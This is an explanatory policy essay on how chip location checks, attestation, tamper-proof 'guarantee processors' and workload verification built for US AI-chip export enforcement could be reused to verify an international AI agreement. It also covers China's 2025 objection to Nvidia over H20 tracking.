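Timing-based location checks would work fairly well under an international agreement. If the United States allowed it, China could put its own landmark server near an American data centre and time the chips' replies with its own clock. China would not have to trust anyone else's measurement of the delay, and the United States could not make a signal travel faster than light.

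The keys are a bigger problem, because whoever puts a key into a chip at the factory could keep a copy. A government that obtained the copy could have another machine answer from the declared site while the real chip was used elsewhere. American export officials can largely ignore this possibility because Nvidia has little reason to help smugglers forge replies, but Chinese inspectors could not ignore it.

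Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods depend partly on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner, who could supply false documents. That may be acceptable when the owner is a company that wants to buy more chips, since each extra check makes cheating more expensive. Under an international agreement, the owner might be acting on a government's orders, and an intelligence service could forge the documents.

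Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to build a device that rivals could both trust. Experts from each side could review an existing design and demand a reason for every choice in it, or the two sides could design a new one together. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. They could also put one side's protective casing inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie think the project could survive if the cost of the security hardware rose from, say, 5 to 10 per cent.

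Even well-designed chips could be altered during manufacture, so Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. That would give about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one altered chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only about 10 per cent if there were 100. Because the test could miss small-scale tampering, they would also put cameras and representatives of each major bloc inside the factories. American export rules give Nvidia no reason to let Chinese inspectors watch its chips being made.

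### Where a chip is and what it computes

Finding a data centre is much easier than finding out what its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues propose six ways to do the second job, which they call "layers" because each could in principle verify an agreement by itself. An agreement could use several at once, so that a failure in one would not be fatal. Export enforcement would contribute unevenly to them:

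| Layer | How it would work | What export enforcement could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the code and data behind each result | Keys and attestation, but not the records |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Very little |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs, while trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Very little |
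| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Experience of handling tips and paying rewards |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some experience from site inspections |
| National intelligence | Governments look for violations with their own spies and surveillance | Knowledge of smuggling networks and front companies |

Attestation could be extended to provide signed records of a chip's work. These records depend on "secure boot", a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. If that software recorded every large job and the owner could not switch it off, the chip could produce a complete history of those jobs. Inspectors could check the history on protected hardware without seeing the trained model. Fleet Intelligence already confirms that newer Nvidia chips are running recognised firmware. An agreement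 would need firmware that keeps these records, and a way to stop Nvidia from approving a replacement that leaves some of them out.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to verify an international agreement. Many of the experts they interviewed recommended reserving a section of the chip solely for security functions, which Nvidia's AI chips don't have. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of related technologies. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but a hardware flaw may require a new chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, nearly 10,000 times the highest estimate of the annual cost of landmark servers.

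Separate devices would avoid some of this difficulty, because engineers could add them to existing data centres and design them purely for security. If a company declared a month of work that should keep 5,000 chips busy, but power meters suggested that all 10,000 chips in the building had run at full speed, half of the computing would be unexplained. A smaller secret job could still go undetected within the estimate's margin of error, and a precise system might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Export enforcers don't need such devices to find out whether a chip has left a country such as Malaysia.

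Verification methods that rely on people are closer to ready. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft. But they expect AI to take over some of this work, which would leave fewer people to report a violation. A reward scheme for smuggling tips would only partly prepare governments to rely on employees' reports under an international agreement. An employee who reports a smuggler to American officials may lose a job, while one who reports a secret state project to foreign inspectors could face prison. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, which each government would have to permit in its most sensitive laboratories.

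Export rules are moving somewhat closer to what an international agreement would need, since audits for the November 2026 rule would give cloud companies practice in accounting for their computing capacity. But an auditor could confirm that a Chinese company had rented 500 chips without learning whether it used them to train a model or forecast the weather. Workload verification would check how the chips were used, but the current Chip Security Act no longer requires Commerce to study it.

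### A design meant for both purposes

One proposal would use the same hardware for export control and for an international agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Petrie and Aarne wrote with Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, describes a security system that manufacturers would add to AI chips. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned the work.

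A "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it. It would read the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip, and could encrypt them or sign statements about them. Ideally, its design would be public so that any government could examine it.

The guarantee processor, the AI chip and its memory would share a tamper-proof enclosure. If sensors detected someone trying to open it, the device would destroy its secret keys and could no longer sign anything. The owner or a regulator could also choose a stronger response, in which the device would ruin the AI chip by burning out tiny fuses. The trigger would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

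The third part is an optional set of rules that the processor could enforce, such as a limit on training. Without these rules, the device would only report. Firmware updates could change the rules as AI developed, and the parties would decide in advance who had to approve a change, which could be the chip's owner or a group of governments. To make sure owners installed the updates, a chip might stop working if it went about three months without one.

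Under the example agreement, each processor would issue a signed receipt for the computation its chip contributed to a model. If three groups of chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 units and the limit was 10, the processors would add up the receipts and report to inspectors only that the total was below 10. The developer would not have to reveal the exact figure, the data or the model. But the processors could not detect how people later used the results, such as whether someone who used a model to look for flaws in a computer system meant to repair them or exploit them.

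For export control, the same device could respond to a landmark server and show that its owner was complying with a licence. Aarne and Petrie think that checks on chips exported to untrusted countries may be among the earliest uses of such hardware. They add that a mechanism for enforcing one country's export controls does not need other countries' trust, although openness about what it did would help sales. Starting with export control is reasonable because engineers can build and test the hardware before rivals agree on a design, but the first version could be one that China would never accept.

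The proposal describes how tools built for export enforcement could later serve an international agreement. Companies that want to protect their AI models from theft would pay for some of the security features, and export rules would require more of them. Early versions might rely on existing network cards, locks, seals and cameras. After a serious AI incident, the major powers might extend these systems to the data centres of leading developers, accept their faults for a time, and work together to design better ones. The four researchers recommend export rules that "create a demand for the technology", including requirements for location checks, encryption and a response to tampering.

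The proposal reveals a weakness in that route. A location check needs only a chip that can prove its identity, so an exporter could satisfy a location rule without a guarantee processor or a new enclosure. Nvidia's decision to rely on software for its foreign neoclouds is consistent with this. Exporters would need the more expensive parts only if a rule required more than location, and the current Chip Security Act does not. The enclosure and the methods for checking complex work could take several years to develop, so a government that waited for an agreement before paying for them might not have them in time.

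### China's response to chip tracking

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has already objected to the idea of tracked chips. On 31 July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed in 2023 to comply with the US export controls of the time. The US government had banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume, according to Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*.

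The regulator gave two reasons. It said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location-tracking features, and that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) says the first point apparently refers to the Chip Security Act. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked Nvidia for an explanation and, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), supporting evidence.

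Nvidia told AP that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". The following week it published a statement that its chips did not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. That statement went beyond the H20 and publicly committed the company against any feature that would let a government disable a customer's chips. Nvidia's later location software is compatible with that position because it only reports information, but a treaty that required chips to shut down when a licence expired would conflict with it.

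More recently, China has protested against the controls themselves. On 17 November 2026 its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead with its rules on remote access and chip licences (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The ministry said the rules broke agreements between the two countries' leaders and endangered the global chip supply, and it asked for talks. The reported complaint did not mention tracking, but it shows how Beijing sees the policy that American location checks would serve.

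### Hostile or familiar

The H20 episode is good evidence that export enforcement can make verification look hostile. The Chip Security Act was still a bill, and no American rule required the H20 to report its location, but the bill and some comments by experts were enough for the Chinese regulator to demand an explanation. Chinese officials could reasonably fear that a tool designed to keep chips out of China would also help the United States find Chinese data centres or switch them off.

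The Chinese regulator's objection to Nvidia's product is weaker evidence that China would reject any form of verification. The regulator may also have wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, in which case no assurance from Nvidia would have satisfied it. The product also came from a foreign company and was subject to foreign law, unlike a device that Chinese engineers had helped to design and that American data centres also had to use. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Each gave up that secrecy because it received something in return, which China would not under export controls.

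Familiarity would matter more in other countries. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have a large gap if companies could train forbidden models in Malaysia or Brazil, so Baker and colleagues would need every country with large AI data centres to take part. Operators there would already know how to enrol chips and explain a missing reply, but they would know the system as a condition imposed by an American supplier. On 23 November 2026, a week before Nvidia announced its requirement, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its export-control list, according to the South Korean news report *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화* (박, 2026). People who encounter location checks alongside blacklists may dislike the checks even if they understand them well.

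Enforcement will probably make American-run checks less acceptable in China, while making the general method more familiar elsewhere. The United States could make its checks more acceptable there by keeping location checks separate from any means of disabling chips, publishing the firmware and running the same checks in its own data centres. Only the first has much support in current policy. The other two would do little to catch smugglers, so enforcement officials are unlikely to fund them.

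### What an agreement could reuse, and what needs its own money

The keys and attestation software on existing chips would be the most useful tools for an international agreement, because they could support a temporary system while the parties designed a safer one. An agreement could also reuse the timing method and the landmark server software, though each side would want to run its own servers and put some of them much closer to the chips.

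Operating experience may be hard to replace, because laboratory tests cannot show how often honest owners' chips stop responding, how many false alarms each inspector can handle, or how data centres dispose of old hardware. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could provide some of this information, but the company holds the data. Other governments would learn from it only if Nvidia or the Commerce Department published the failures as well as the successes. Most of this experience would also come from companies that want to stay on good terms with their supplier, so it would be weak evidence of how well the system could withstand a government trying to defeat it.

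Methods for checking computation would need separate funding, as would network taps, sensors, stronger enclosures and computer clusters that both sides could trust to analyse the results. Baker and colleagues suggest funding from government AI institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the American military's research agency. They also call for pilot projects and for independent teams to attack the designs. Some of this work has started without export controls. The UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, and ARIA funded the work on flexible guarantees.

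A larger verification programme could be part of a government's own AI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes seven proposals for what the United States should do if it ever brought the development of human-level AI under direct government control. One is a dedicated project to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI, with other countries helping to set the standards. People whose main task was to prepare for an agreement would then develop the verification methods, but the proposal depends on a centralised programme that does not exist.

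Government purchasing is a more practical source of demand. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests adding tamper protection and attestation to FedRAMP, the American security standard for cloud services that federal agencies use, and to the requirements for chips in high-security government systems. Cloud companies would then have to install these tools in American data centres, which export controls do not cover and which China would most want to check.
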